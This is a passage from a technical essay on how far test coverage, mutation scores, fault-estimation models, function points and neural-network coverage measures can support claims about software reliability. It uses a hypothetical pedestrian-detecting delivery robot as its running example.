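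The same could happen to the robot. Suppose it is required to brake when a person is within 6 metres, but the programmer typed 4. A model given only the code may well write a test in which a person stands 5 metres away and the expected result is to drive on. The test executes the rule, adds to coverage and passes, but it will fail if somebody later corrects the threshold. Mutation testing does not solve this, because it needs a suite that passes on the current code and so excludes the tests that would expose the fault.

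Tests of correct code can also have high coverage and still be weak. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 12 models to generate tests for two sets of Python programs. On the easier set, the tests executed 92% of statements but killed only 50% of mutants. On the other set, 3,909 more complex functions from real projects, they executed 45% of statements and killed 40% of mutants. Coverage halved between the two sets, while the mutation score fell by less than ten points. The comparison is rough because the mutants also differ, but 92% coverage on the easier set did not mean that testing was nearly complete.

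Hamidi and colleagues studied what happens when language models write both the program and the tests. Five models produced 233,300 solutions to published Python exercises, and 73,785 behaved differently from the reference solution. The researchers discarded the easy faults, which at least a quarter of the available tests would trigger, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each exercise and model, 6,066 in all. For each fault, they built 100 test suites for each of three criteria: statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score. They picked tests at random and kept each one that raised the suite's score on the criterion, until the suite scored as high as the full pool of generated tests.

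The paper distinguishes triggering a fault, where the program's output becomes wrong, from detecting it, where the test reports the output as wrong. On average, suites built for branch coverage triggered 38.9% of the faults, those for statement coverage 32.9% and those for mutation 32.2%. The abstract describes mutation as marginally better than coverage, but these averages don't support that. Suites for all three criteria detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults, so roughly 19 out of 20 triggered faults went undetected. The tests would surely have done better on easier faults, but the faults studied are the ones most likely to survive ordinary testing.

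The researchers then hid the faulty code and asked the models to work out the expected answers from the exercise's description. Average detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points, and in the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%. The reported rates improved for suites chosen by mutation score but did not change for the other two criteria, which is odd because better expected answers should help any suite that triggers a fault.

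Tests with a high mutation score can also miss faults. In Sion and April (2026), *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a coding agent wrote three small web services and tests for them. The programs were correct, and the tests had a median mutation score of 95.2%. The researchers then ran the tests on versions with 46 planted faults, each a single local change that a small set of routine tests had failed to catch. The agent's tests caught 85.1% of them. A second copy of the same model, working from the specification without seeing the first copy's conversation, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. Tests written by a model from another company had a mutation score of 96.6% but caught 85.1% of the planted faults.

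Some of the missed faults concerned who owns what. In one, the program recognised a repeated payment only within the same login session, but the specification required it to recognise repeats by the same user across sessions. The agent had programmed this correctly but had not tested it. The study is small, and one of the three services showed no difference between the agent's tests and the second copy's. But it suggests that a builder's tests can score highly and still miss requirements the builder overlooked when testing, because the score is based on changes to code rather than on a list of what users need.

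### Coverage and failures after release

The evidence so far concerns faults that experimenters already know about. In *Code Coverage and Postrelease Defects*, Kochhar and colleagues (2017) studied bugs reported after release in 100 open-source Java projects. They found no significant correlation between coverage and these bugs, whether they compared whole projects or single files.

Decades earlier, Piwowarski, Ohba and Caruso (1993) reported a similar result from IBM in *Coverage Measurement Experience During Function Test*. Users of an operating system sometimes found more errors in its better-covered parts than elsewhere. Mean time to failure correlated more strongly with how heavily people used the system than with coverage. We would expect this if reliability depends on the operational profile. The robot's braking rule may have far better coverage than its battery code and still fail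 more often, because it runs ten times a second.

Neither finding proves that coverage is useless. Teams often test the riskiest files hardest, and popular programs attract more bug reports, so the comparisons could easily hide a real benefit. Some evidence of a benefit comes from a 2009 study by Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong, quoted in Malaiya's lecture slides *Test Coverage & Defects* (2024). Using data from the telecommunications company Avaya, the study found that field problems fell linearly as coverage rose, while testing effort grew exponentially. For example, if each further ten points of coverage removed ten field problems but doubled the testing effort, going from 80% to 90% would prevent as many problems as going from 60% to 70%, but would take four times as much additional effort.

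### From coverage to an estimate of remaining faults

Several researchers have tried to go further and calculate how many faults remain from the coverage achieved. Malaiya and colleagues have developed one such model since 1994. It starts from the observation that testing has diminishing returns. Early tests execute a lot of new code and find many faults, and later ones add less and less. The model describes both with logarithms of the testing time t:

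```
share of faults found:   C0 = a0 × ln(1 + b0 × t)
coverage:                C  = (1 / a2) × ln(1 + b × t)
```

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first removes time altogether. With a1 standing for b0 / b, this leaves

```
C0 = a0 × ln(1 + a1 × (exp(a2 × C) − 1))
```

A project estimates a0, a1 and a2 by fitting the curve to its own record of coverage and faults found. In an invented example, the robot's team does this for its hand-written code and gets a0 = 0.4, a1 = 0.02 and a2 = 6. At 80% branch coverage, a2 × C is 4.8, and exp(4.8) is 121.5. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 0.02 and adding 1 gives 3.41. The natural logarithm of 3.41 is 1.227, and multiplying that by 0.4 gives 0.49, so the tests have found an estimated 49% of the faults.

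| Branch coverage | Estimated share of faults found |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 88% |

If the team has found 27 faults, the estimated total is 27 / 0.49, or about 55, so about 28 remain. The curve is flat at first, bends upwards at about 65% coverage, and is nearly a straight line after that. Malaiya calls the bend the knee. In a program that has already been tested heavily, the knee comes at higher coverage because the faults that are easy to find are gone.

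Malaiya applies the model to a program from the European Space Agency with 33 known faults, 28 of which the tests had found. He allows for 5% of the code being dead and estimates how many faults testing would have found at 95% coverage.

| Type of coverage | Coverage achieved | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 82% | 36 |
| Branch | 70% | 44 |
| P-use (from where a variable gets its value to where a decision uses it) | 67% | 48 |

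All three estimated totals are of the right order of magnitude. The number of faults still to be found is much less certain because it is the difference between two similar numbers. The estimates are 8, 16 or 20, depending on the type of coverage, while people knew of 5. Malaiya expects stricter criteria to give closer estimates. That may be right if the program contains undiscovered faults, but the known faults are not enough to confirm it.

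The parameters also don't carry over from one program to another. Malaiya recounts that Vouk, who supplied some of the data, had measured several programs that independent teams had written to do the same job. Testers had found different numbers of faults in them at equal coverage, and Vouk concluded that no model was possible. Malaiya replies that the programs probably differed in how easily tests reveal their faults, or in how much testing they had already had. A team would then have to fit the curve separately for each program, and would need to find enough faults in each one to do so.

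Even a perfect estimate of 28 remaining faults would not give the robot's reliability, which also depends on how often each fault causes a failure (the fault's "size" in Strigini and Littlewood's sense). If each fault causes a failure in one encounter in a million, and no two cause a failure in the same encounter, the robot fails about once in 36,000 encounters. If each causes a failure once in 10,000 encounters, the robot fails about once in 360.

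Piwowarski and colleagues built a different model, which takes account of how often the tests execute the same code. They divide the program into ten equal groups of code and assume that faults cluster. The first group holds 20% of them, and each later group holds four fifths as many as the one before. Every round of testing adds one new group, runs all the earlier ones again and removes half of the faults that remain in the groups it runs. After five rounds, half the code has been run. The first group has been through five rounds and lost 31/32 of its faults, the second has lost 15/16, and so on down to a half for the fifth. Weighting these by the groups' shares gives

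0.194 + 0.150 + 0.112 + 0.077 + 0.041 = 0.574, or about 57%

At 50% coverage, the tests have removed 57% of the faults, close to the 60% that IBM's testers usually saw in a first session. A sixth round raises coverage to 60% and the share of faults removed to about 66%.

The model fit less convincingly when the researchers tried it on a real project, part of an operating system with 780,000 lines of code. To match the project's record, they had to assume that each round removed 90% of the faults in the code it ran at first, 70% in the fifth round and 85% after that. A model whose main parameter has to change between rounds can describe past testing well, but it gives no firm basis for predicting the next round.

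### Discounting tests that repeat themselves

Coverage has a more modest use in reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures seen during testing and extrapolate it to predict how often the program will fail later. A program can look reliable after a long stretch without failures only because the tests no longer exercise anything new. Piwowarski and colleagues observed that rerunning the same tests in the same order found no new errors.

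Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001), in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*, correct for this by counting only a fraction of the running time of any test that neither raises coverage nor causes a failure. Suppose the robot's team simulates 2,000 encounters without a failure, and 1,500 of them add no coverage. If each of those 1,500 counts for a tenth, the team has the equivalent of 500 + 150 = 650 failure-free encounters. In the cases that Chen, Lyu and Wong studied, the correction removed the overestimate of reliability.

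The correction suits programs in which new behaviour usually means running code that earlier tests did not run. It could easily go wrong for the robot, because a single photograph already covers all of the network's code. If the team then tests 1,000 new pedestrians on rainy nights and sees no failures, the correction discounts those tests as if they repeated the first photograph.

Methods that derive fault counts or reliability from coverage assume that the program contains a finite set of faults, that the code changes only through repairs, and that each fault belongs to a piece of code, so that executing the code gives the tests a chance to reveal it. IBM's project did not meet the second assumption, because it gained about 90,000 lines during testing. Estimating failures in use also requires tests that resemble use. Learned components break the third assumption most plainly. The network's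 code is fully covered from the start, so the formula with the parameters above would estimate that 88% of its faults had already been found.

### What a coverage figure can support

Low coverage is good evidence that testing is incomplete. If tests have never executed the code that handles a closed passage, they cannot have revealed a fault in it, whatever the operational profile. Low coverage often surprises the people who wrote the tests. When testers at IBM first measured statement coverage, it was between 50% and 60%, although some of them had guessed 90% or more. They used the coverage reports to write better tests and reached 70% to 80%.

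High coverage answers the objection that much of the code is untested, but it does not show that failures will be rare in use. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program and advise against making it a quality target. A branch of the robot's code that no test has executed is a reason to delay release, but an operator cannot work out from full coverage of the braking rule how often the robot will miss someone in the rain.

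## How function points are counted and what they say about defects

Engineers have measured program size in lines of code since the late 1960s, according to *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999). But a line of assembly language and a line of a high-level language differ greatly in the effort they take and in what they do. In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed counting functions instead. People who use the count as evidence about reliability reason that a bigger program should contain more defects, and that more defects should lead to more failures.

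### Albrecht's method and the current one

Albrecht's first version gave 4 points to each input, 5 to each output, 4 to each inquiry and 10 to each master file. The analyst added the points and adjusted the total by up to 25% in either direction for the difficulty of the project. The International Function Point Users Group (IFPUG) now maintains the method, which has five types of component and three grades of complexity. *Updating Weight Values for Function Point Counting* (Xia, Ho and colleagues, 2009) lists the weights.

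| Component | What it is | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External input | Data that comes in and changes what the program stores or does | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| External output | Data that goes out after some calculation | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| External inquiry | A simple look-up | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Internal logical file | A group of data that the program keeps up to date | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| External interface file | A group of data that the program consults but another program keeps up to date | 5 | 7 | 10 |

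Albrecht's four original numbers survive in the "average" column.

The analyst grades an input, output or inquiry by counting its data fields and the files it uses. An input that uses two files is graded low with up to 4 fields, average with 5 to 15, and high with 16 or more. The analyst grades a file by counting its fields and its kinds of record.

The last step adjusts the count for the system as a whole. The analyst rates each of 14 general characteristics, such as how important a fast response is, from 0 to 5.

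```
unadjusted points = sum of (number of components × weight)
adjustment factor = 0.65 + 0.01 × (sum of the 14 ratings)
function points   = unadjusted points × adjustment factor
```

The factor runs from 0.65 to 1.35, so the same functions can be worth twice as many points in one system as in another. Many analysts leave it out and report the unadjusted total.

### The robot in function points

The robot's count depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the program. Suppose that the network is inside it and the camera and rangefinder are outside. Each sensor then delivers one input. The brake command is an output, because the program calculates it. The map is an internal file, because the robot updates it as it drives. All four components are simple enough to grade as low:

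3 + 3 + 4 + 7 = 17

If the 14 ratings add up to 35, the adjustment factor is exactly 1 and the total stays at 17.

The camera's input gets three points, although a picture may have a million pixels. Counting every pixel as a separate field would raise the input's complexity rating from low to average, which adds one point.

Other choices are defensible. An analyst who treats the picture and the distance as a single input will get 14 points. Another might count the network's parameters as a file that the training team's software maintains and the robot only reads, which adds 5 points for a total of 22.

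### The robot in data movements

COSMIC, a newer method and also an ISO standard, uses no grades or weights. The analyst lists the data movements the program needs to do its job. An entry brings a group of related data in from a user, a device or another program, and an exit sends one out. A read fetches a group from storage, and a write puts one there. Each movement counts as one unit.

| Data movement in the robot | Type | Units |
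|---|---|---|
| A picture arrives from the camera | Entry | 1 |
| A distance arrives from the rangefinder | Entry | 1 |
| The program consults the map | Read | 1 |
| The program updates the map | Write | 1 |
| The brake command goes out | Exit | 1 |
| Total | | 5 |

COSMIC also involves choices. If a clock starts the program ten times a second, a strict analyst may count the clock's signal as another entry, for a total of 6. (The 17 and the 5 are in different units, so it would be wrong to conclude that one method finds the robot three times as large.)

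Suppose the developers retrain the network twice. On rainy nights, one version brakes for nearly everyone, and the other, trained on badly labelled pictures, misses half the people. The robot still has two inputs, one output and one file, and data still moves in the same five ways, so both versions have 17 function points and 5 COSMIC units, in the dry town and in the wet one. Linking these counts to reliability requires additional information about how many defects programs of a given size contain and how often those defects cause failures.

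### Objections to the arithmetic

Low, average and high rank files by complexity but don't measure how far apart they are. Function point analysis replaces these ranks with numbers such as 7, 10 and 15, and adds them up. Kitchenham objected in 1997 that this makes no more sense than adding the labels themselves, as de Castro and Hernandes report in *A Metric of Software Size as a Tool for IT Governance* (2018). One highly complex file counts for as much as five simple inputs, but nobody has established that the file contains five times as much of anything as one simple input.

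Xia and colleagues point out that Albrecht set the weights by "debate and trial", using data-processing systems at a single company. They also found problems at the boundaries between grades. A file with three kinds of record gets 7 points if it has 19 fields, but 10 if it has either 20 or 50. If the robot's map had three kinds of record and 19 fields, adding a field for the date of the last roadworks would raise the robot's total from 17 to 20.

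One reply is that a size measure can be useful despite being poor measurement theory, as long as it predicts effort. De Castro and Hernandes cite work from the 1980s in which it did. When Xia and colleagues recalibrated the weights on an international database of finished projects, the accuracy of effort estimates improved by 22% on average. De Castro and Hernandes replaced the three grades with a formula that rises smoothly with the number of fields and files, and their measure correlated more strongly with effort than function points did on the data they analysed. Both results support using function points to estimate cost, as Albrecht intended, but neither concerns failures.

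The objection about ranks doesn't apply to COSMIC, which doesn't use them. The consortium behind the method, also called COSMIC, argues that people can add and subtract its measurements as they would distances. That seems right, but the method gives equal weight to a picture that the network must interpret and a battery reading that the program merely passes on.

A second dispute is about whether different analysts get the same count. Chris Kemerer tested this in a field experiment, published in 1993, in which pairs of analysts counted the same systems. Their totals typically differed by a little over 10%. Some people had feared a much larger difference, and an error of that size matters little in a cost estimate that may be wrong by half for other reasons. The gap between 14 and 22 for the robot is wider because the standard rules were written for business systems, so an analyst has to decide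 how a sensor or a parameter file fits them. Fenton and Neil were less confident about ordinary use, and called function point analysis very hard to do properly.

The most serious objection to using function points for autonomous software is that they leave out internal calculation. None of the ISO methods for measuring functional size includes the complexity of algorithms. A variant called feature points adds a count of algorithms for systems with a lot of internal processing, but it would presumably count a robot's neural network as one algorithm, regardless of how well the developers had trained it. De Castro and Hernandes add that function points ignore requirements such as response time, so the software for a robot that must brake within a tenth of a second gets the same count as the software for one that may take two seconds.

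Their own measure includes a rule for maintenance that changes only an algorithm, not the fields or files. Such a change to an output counts as 1 unit, a quarter of the points for a simple output. Retraining the robot's network would fit this description and count as 1 unit, whether the new network missed half as many people as the old one or twice as many.

### When one learned function covers a whole task

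COSMIC has been popular for embedded software, which runs inside machines, and has also been applied to automated driving. *Autonomous Real-Time Software & Systems Testing* (Fehlmann, 2018) uses it to measure software for truck platooning, in which several trucks follow one another closely under computer control. The count is 90 data movements: 35 entries, 27 exits, 9 reads and 19 writes. The part that drives around obstacles accounts for 21 of them. It receives the position and the road conditions, sends steering and braking commands to the trucks, and logs the results. Detecting an obstacle counts as one entry, a message from a sensor. It would still count as one if the sensor contained a neural network trained on millions of pictures, even though a platoon's safety might depend more on that network than on the other 20 movements together.

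*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) explains why counting functions fails for such systems. SQuaRE is a family of ISO standards for software quality, and many of its measures are counts of functions, tasks or contexts. One of them, functional completeness, compares the number of missing functions with the number specified. If a parcel-tracking website has 40 specified functions and two are missing, the result is 5%. This works because people divided the website into functions when they specified it. In a pedestrian detector, one large function covers the whole task, and a set of pictures specifies it. The function works on most of the pictures and fails on some, so it can't be counted as either present or missing.

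They propose dividing the data instead of the program. Developers, with help from people who know the application, split the pictures by type of pedestrian and by weather, and treat each part as a small function. For the robot, they might distinguish adults, children and wheelchair users, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 functions. If the network does well enough on all of them except adults on rainy nights, one function in 12 is missing.

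The developers still have to decide what counts as well enough. A network can succeed and fail within the same part of the data, so Kuwajima and Ishikawa want each measure to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. The result also depends on how finely the developers divide the pictures. If they separate dark coats from pale ones, there are 24 functions, and the failure with dark coats might count as one failed function out of 24, although the robot is the same.

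Unlike the function point count, the number of missing functions can change when the network changes. If retraining fixes the network's failures on rainy nights, the number falls to zero. But it falls because somebody tested the new network on pictures of rainy nights, and the same test results would give a failure rate for those nights without counting functions.

### From size to remaining faults

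For conventional software, people have long used size to predict how many faults will remain at release:

```
faults remaining = function points × defects per function point × share not removed
```

Suppose that a company's earlier projects had five defects per function point, including mistakes in requirements and design, and that its reviews and tests removed 85% of them. For the robot's 17 function points, the estimate is 17 × 5 × 0.15 = 12.75, or about 13 remaining defects. If the company removed 95% instead, the estimate would be about 4. The estimate depends heavily on the removal rate, which is hard to know because calculating it requires the number of defects that reviews and tests missed, and the company learns of these only when users run into them.

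Companies without good records often use industry averages. The consultant Capers Jones has published some of the best known, but DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* notes that every data point in one of his tables stayed the same over 13 years. Languages and tools changed a lot in that time, so one would expect at least some of the averages to change too.

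Defect rates per line of code also vary widely. Hatton (1997) gives an average of about six faults per thousand lines for "good" software across many languages and projects, and 0.5 to 1 with the best techniques. If each of the robot's 2,000 hand-written statements occupies a line, that means about 12 faults at the average rate and one or two with the best techniques. The operator cannot tell from size alone which rate applies. In *Familiar Metric Management*, QSM, a company that sells estimation tools, bases its defect equation on size, effort, development time and productivity, on the reasonable assumption that people who hurry make more mistakes per hour.

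Rome Laboratory, a US Air Force research centre, published a more elaborate version in 1992. It starts from a typical fault density for the kind of application and multiplies it by factors for the development process and the code. IEEE 1633, a recommended practice for software reliability, also covers predictions that teams make before they have any failures to count. In Britain, SARS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* includes a worked example of a prediction method that it presents as best practice. Its terms include thousands of lines of code, latent error density and mean time between failures.

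Experts who ranked software measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed direct evidence, such as observed failures, above function points. Their judgement seems sound, because a prediction from size relies on both the function point count and the defect averages, which are each uncertain. So far, such a prediction has also given only a number of faults.

### From remaining faults to failures

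Musa proposed a way to turn faults into a failure rate. He defined one pass through a program as the execution of as many instructions as the program contains. The fault exposure ratio, K, is the average number of failures that each remaining fault causes per pass. The failure rate is then

```
failures per second = passes per second × K × faults remaining
```

Musa reported values of K of a few in ten million for the projects he studied. If K is 4 in ten million, the robot's hand-written code makes ten passes a second, and 13 faults remain, the failure rate is 10 × 0.0000004 × 13 = 0.000052 failures a second, or roughly one failure in five hours of driving. With 4 faults remaining, it would be about one in 17 hours.

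These estimates of reliability depend on assumptions that are doubtful for the robot. If the developers install a faster processor and run the rule 20 times a second, the predicted failure rate doubles, even though the robot meets the same people and may well notice them sooner. K also comes from other programs in other uses, so the formula gives the same answer for both towns unless someone estimates K separately for each. The 13 faults are an average for handwritten software, so there is no good reason to expect them to include the network's failure to recognise a woman in a dark coat.

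Even for conventional software, there is still too little data to be confident that any proposed reliability model predicts consistently better than the others, according to Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models*. Musa, Iannino and Okumoto discussed 18 such models in their 1987 book.

A more basic problem is that K is an average over faults that can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. In a 1984 paper, Adams grouped faults in IBM data by the average time each would take to cause a failure for one user. The faults that cause failures least often take about 5,000 years, and those that cause them most often take about 1.6 years. Here are three programs, each with ten remaining faults.

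| The ten faults | Failures per year | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| All of the rarest class | 10 / 5,000 = 0.002 | 500 years |
| Nine of the rarest, one of the commonest | 9 / 5,000 + 1 / 1.6 = 0.63 | 1.6 years |
| All of the commonest class | 10 / 1.6 = 6.25 | 2 months |

The first and last programs have the same number of faults, but one fails about 3,000 times as often as the other. In the middle program, a single fault causes nearly all the failures.

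Real programs are closer to the middle case. Hatton, writing about systems that fail repeatedly in the same way, says that only about 2% of the faults in Adams's study caused most of the failures. Adams was studying whether customers should install fixes before they had problems. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults early in a program's life. Later, the typical user did better to wait for a problem before installing a fix, partly because fixes could introduce new faults.

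Rare faults matter more when many copies of a program are in use. If an operator has 1,000 robots and each has ten faults of the rarest class, the fleet will have a failure about every six months. *Research Report*, a paper that models errors found after release, likewise notes that many low-probability errors can together cause failures at a significant rate. An operator of a large fleet therefore has some reason to care about the number of faults as well as their size, but still needs to know how rare they are.

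### Fenton and Neil's critique

By the late 1990s researchers had published many models for predicting defects from size and complexity. In 1999 Fenton and Neil reviewed them in *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*. They found serious problems with the statistics and the data, and considered the models weak because nobody knew the relationship between defects and failures.

*Software metrics*, their companion paper, describes a study by Fenton and Ohlsson of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. The researchers recorded the faults in each module across two releases. In both, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that had almost no faults in operation. This is evidence against the common assumption among managers that a few bad modules cause trouble both in testing and in use.

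Fenton and Neil suggest that the missing factor is testing effort. A high density of faults found before release can be a sign of thorough testing. Suppose testers find 30 faults in the robot's route planner and 2 in its battery code, and the two parts are the same size. Testers have found 15 times as many faults per function point in the planner, but if they spent three weeks on it and an afternoon on the battery code, the planner may now have far fewer faults left. The researchers had no record of testing effort for the commercial system, so this explanation is plausible but unproven, and they did not claim that the pattern holds everywhere.

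In the same data, bigger modules had more faults, and lines of code predicted a module's total faults reasonably well. Line counts predicted faults per line very poorly, so a module's size does not show whether its code is worse than that of other modules. The complexity measures did no better, because they rose and fell with size.

Fenton and Neil proposed combining size with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a model that links causes and effects by probabilities and is unrelated to the robot's neural network. In such a model, finding few faults would make many remaining faults likely if there had been little testing, but unlikely if testing had been thorough. A size-based estimate can also be a starting point that later evidence updates. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a class of reliability models that begin with prior information, such as an expected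 fault density. The starting point matters less as failure data accumulates.

Researchers now have more data to work with. In *Retrospective* (2025), a look back at two decades of defect prediction, Tim Menzies describes PROMISE, a repository he and a colleague started that grew to hundreds of data sets on defects, effort and other topics. Practice in the car industry has changed less. Heidrich, Kläs and colleagues report in *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development* (2021) that manufacturers commonly give their suppliers a fixed list of complexity measures with thresholds the code must meet. They write that how each measure affects quality is unclear and varies from case to case, and that different tools can give different values for what appears to be the same measure. They also note that these lists usually cover only source code, whereas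 the quality of a learned component depends on things such as its training data.

### Where function points help

Function points are still useful for managing quality, particularly for comparing defect counts between programs in different languages. Suppose a delivery company's booking program has 6,000 lines and users report 30 defects in its first year. The company rewrites it in a more compact language. The new version offers the same functions in 2,000 lines, and users report 20 defects.

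| Version | Lines | Defects | Defects per 1,000 lines | Defects per function point (50 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,000 | 30 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Rewritten | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.4 |

Quality has halved when measured by lines of code but improved by a third when measured by function points, and users would agree that it has improved. The comparison is fair only if people used both versions about equally and in the same way, since people don't report defects they never encounter.

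Function points can also be counted early in a project. If testing found about four defects per function point in similar projects, a team planning a 50-point program can expect to find and fix around 200, and can budget for that. If the testers want to stop after finding 60, the manager has a reason to ask why before the program is released. The program may be unusually good or the tests unusually weak, and the manager cannot tell which from the function point count.

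Function points are also commonly used in contracts. De Castro and Hernandes, who work for Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, report that Brazilian federal bodies use them when buying software development, and that over a third of the country's software companies use them to measure size. Paying for functions delivered gives a supplier no incentive to pad the code. But the buyer would pay the full price for the robot's braking function whichever network the supplier had installed, so the contract would need a separate requirement for how well the network detects people.

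### Fehlmann's proposal to size the tests

Thomas Fehlmann, a software measurement consultant in Zürich, uses functional size differently, measuring the tests of an autonomous system in the same units as the system itself. He starts by objecting to the usual measure of defect density, which divides the number of entries in a bug-tracking system by the number of lines of code. Several entries may describe variants of one bug, and lines of code mean little to a customer. He asks how anyone could use this measure to compare the software in Google's car with the software in Nissan's.

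In his scheme, the size of a test is the number of data movements it executes, and the size of a test suite is the sum of its tests' sizes. Test coverage is the share of the system's data movements that at least one test executes. The defect count is the number of data movements that a detected defect affects.

Suppose the robot's team runs three tests, each of which supplies a picture and a distance and checks the brake command. Each test executes three data movements, so the total test size is 9. Coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60%, because no test reads or updates the map. The team then adds a fourth test, a short delivery that uses all five movements. Total test size rises to 14 and coverage to 100%. If the brake command is wrong in one test, the defect count is 1.

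Fehlmann counts the data movements that the required functions need, so this measure can reveal omissions that code coverage misses. If the requirements call for a warning message from a faulty rangefinder, that message is a sixth data movement. It stays uncovered until somebody tests it, even if no programmer has written the code to receive it.

Fehlmann also checks whether testing effort matches what customers care about. In one example, he weights eight user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do) by importance and works out how a total test size of 198 is distributed over them. The distance between the desired weights and the actual ones is 0.06, within his target of 0.10. To estimate reliability this way, a team would have to replace the importance weights with the probabilities in the operational profile. The two can differ a lot, because customers may rightly give an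 emergency stop the highest priority even if it happens once a year.

Testing during operation is the part of the proposal that best suits autonomous software. Fehlmann and Kranich presented it in *Autonomous Real-time Software & Systems Testing* (2017), and COSMIC (2020) announced a book in which Fehlmann sets out the theory. In the platooning example, the software tests each truck that requests to join and generates more test cases to suit its load and the condition of the road. The simplest new cases change only the data, as when the robot's team repeats a test with a darker coat. Others keep the same controls but require a different response, as when the robot should brake sooner on an icy pavement. The most ambitious have new controls and new responses.

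A robot that moved to the wet town could this way get tests for local weather that no count of its functions would have suggested. The sizing units add little at that point. Bernet and Fehlmann say in *Tools for ART* that they chose COSMIC because it is popular for embedded software, and that other sizing methods would also work if some imprecision is acceptable. A thousand new tests on rainy nights, each with three data movements, would raise the robot's test size by 3,000 and leave its coverage at 100%. The defect count would be 1 whether the robot missed one person in those tests or all thousand, because the brake command is the only data movement affected in both cases.

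## Coverage measures for neural networks

A single picture can execute all of a network's code, so researchers have looked for other measures of coverage. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input gave 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the units. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

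DeepXplore is also a program that generates tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task, and it starts from an input on which they all agree. It then changes the input step by step in the direction that most increases this sum:

```
  confidence of the other networks in the original answer
− λ1 × confidence of one chosen network in that answer
+ λ2 × output of one unit that no test has activated yet
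```

The tester sets the weights λ1 and λ2 and limits the changes to ones that could really happen, such as dimmer light or dirt on the lens. The search stops when the networks disagree. At least one of them is then probably wrong, and the tester can find this out without labeling the picture. In one case, a driving network steered correctly to the left, but turned right into the guardrail when the same picture was slightly darker.

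The robot's developers could darken a picture of a pedestrian until one of three networks stopped detecting her. But if all three had been trained on the same pictures, few of them taken on wet nights, they might all stop detecting her at the same level of darkness, and the program would find no disagreement.

Pei and colleagues ran the program on 15 networks for recognising digits and photographs, steering cars and detecting malware. It found thousands of errors, on average one within a second on a laptop. Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly on purpose to make a network err. Retraining on the new tests improved accuracy by up to 3%. These are good results for the search as a whole, but the search looks for disagreement between networks as well as coverage. Pei and colleagues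 themselves warn that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors.

### Neuron coverage on a six-unit network

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the parameters of a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and two layers of three ReLU units. Suppose the robot used this network, and the inputs were the picture's brightness, b, and the strength of any upright outline in it, o, both between 0 and 1.

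```
unit 1 = ReLU(4b + o)
unit 2 = ReLU(−2o)
unit 3 = ReLU(o − b)
unit 4 = ReLU( 2 × unit 1 − 7 × unit 2 +     unit 3)
unit 5 = ReLU( 3 × unit 1 + 6 × unit 2 − 5 × unit 3)
unit 6 = ReLU(   − unit 1 + 4 × unit 2 + 9 × unit 3)
```

The last step is invented for the robot. The score is half of unit 6, minus half of unit 5, minus 2, and p is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

| Picture | b | o | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | p |
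|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a pale coat at night | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Empty pavement at noon | 1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Woman in a dark coat at night | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.27 |

The team tests the first two pictures, and the network gets both right. Together the pictures activate every unit except unit 2. With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage is 5 / 6, or 83%. No further picture can raise it, because unit 2's sum is −2 times the outline, which is never above zero. The team then tests the third picture, on which the robot fails because the network misses the woman. This picture activates the same five units, and coverage had already reached its maximum before the team tested it.

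The figure also depends on the threshold. The first two pictures give 83% coverage at a threshold of 0, 50% at 5 and 17% at 10, and the task of detecting people gives no reason to prefer any of these thresholds. The effect is similarly large on real networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 5,000 texts gave 97% coverage of Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, at a threshold of 0.25 and 37% at 0.75.

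### Sections and pairs

Neuron coverage treats a unit as either on or off. In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed a finer measure, k-multisection coverage. The tester records each unit's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

```
k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of units)
```

Suppose unit 6 ranged from 0 to 8 in training. The first two pictures give outputs of 8 and 0. If k is 2, they reach both sections, and the woman's picture, at 2.7, adds nothing. If k is 4, they reach two of the four sections, and her picture reaches another. Whether her picture counts as new therefore depends on k, which the tester chose.

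Definitions also differ. Ren and colleagues count sections, as above, whereas Huang and colleagues count a unit only when the tests have reached all its sections. Under the stricter rule, unit 6 would count when k is 2 but not when k is 4, with or without the woman's picture.

Two related measures count outputs outside the range seen in training. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it.

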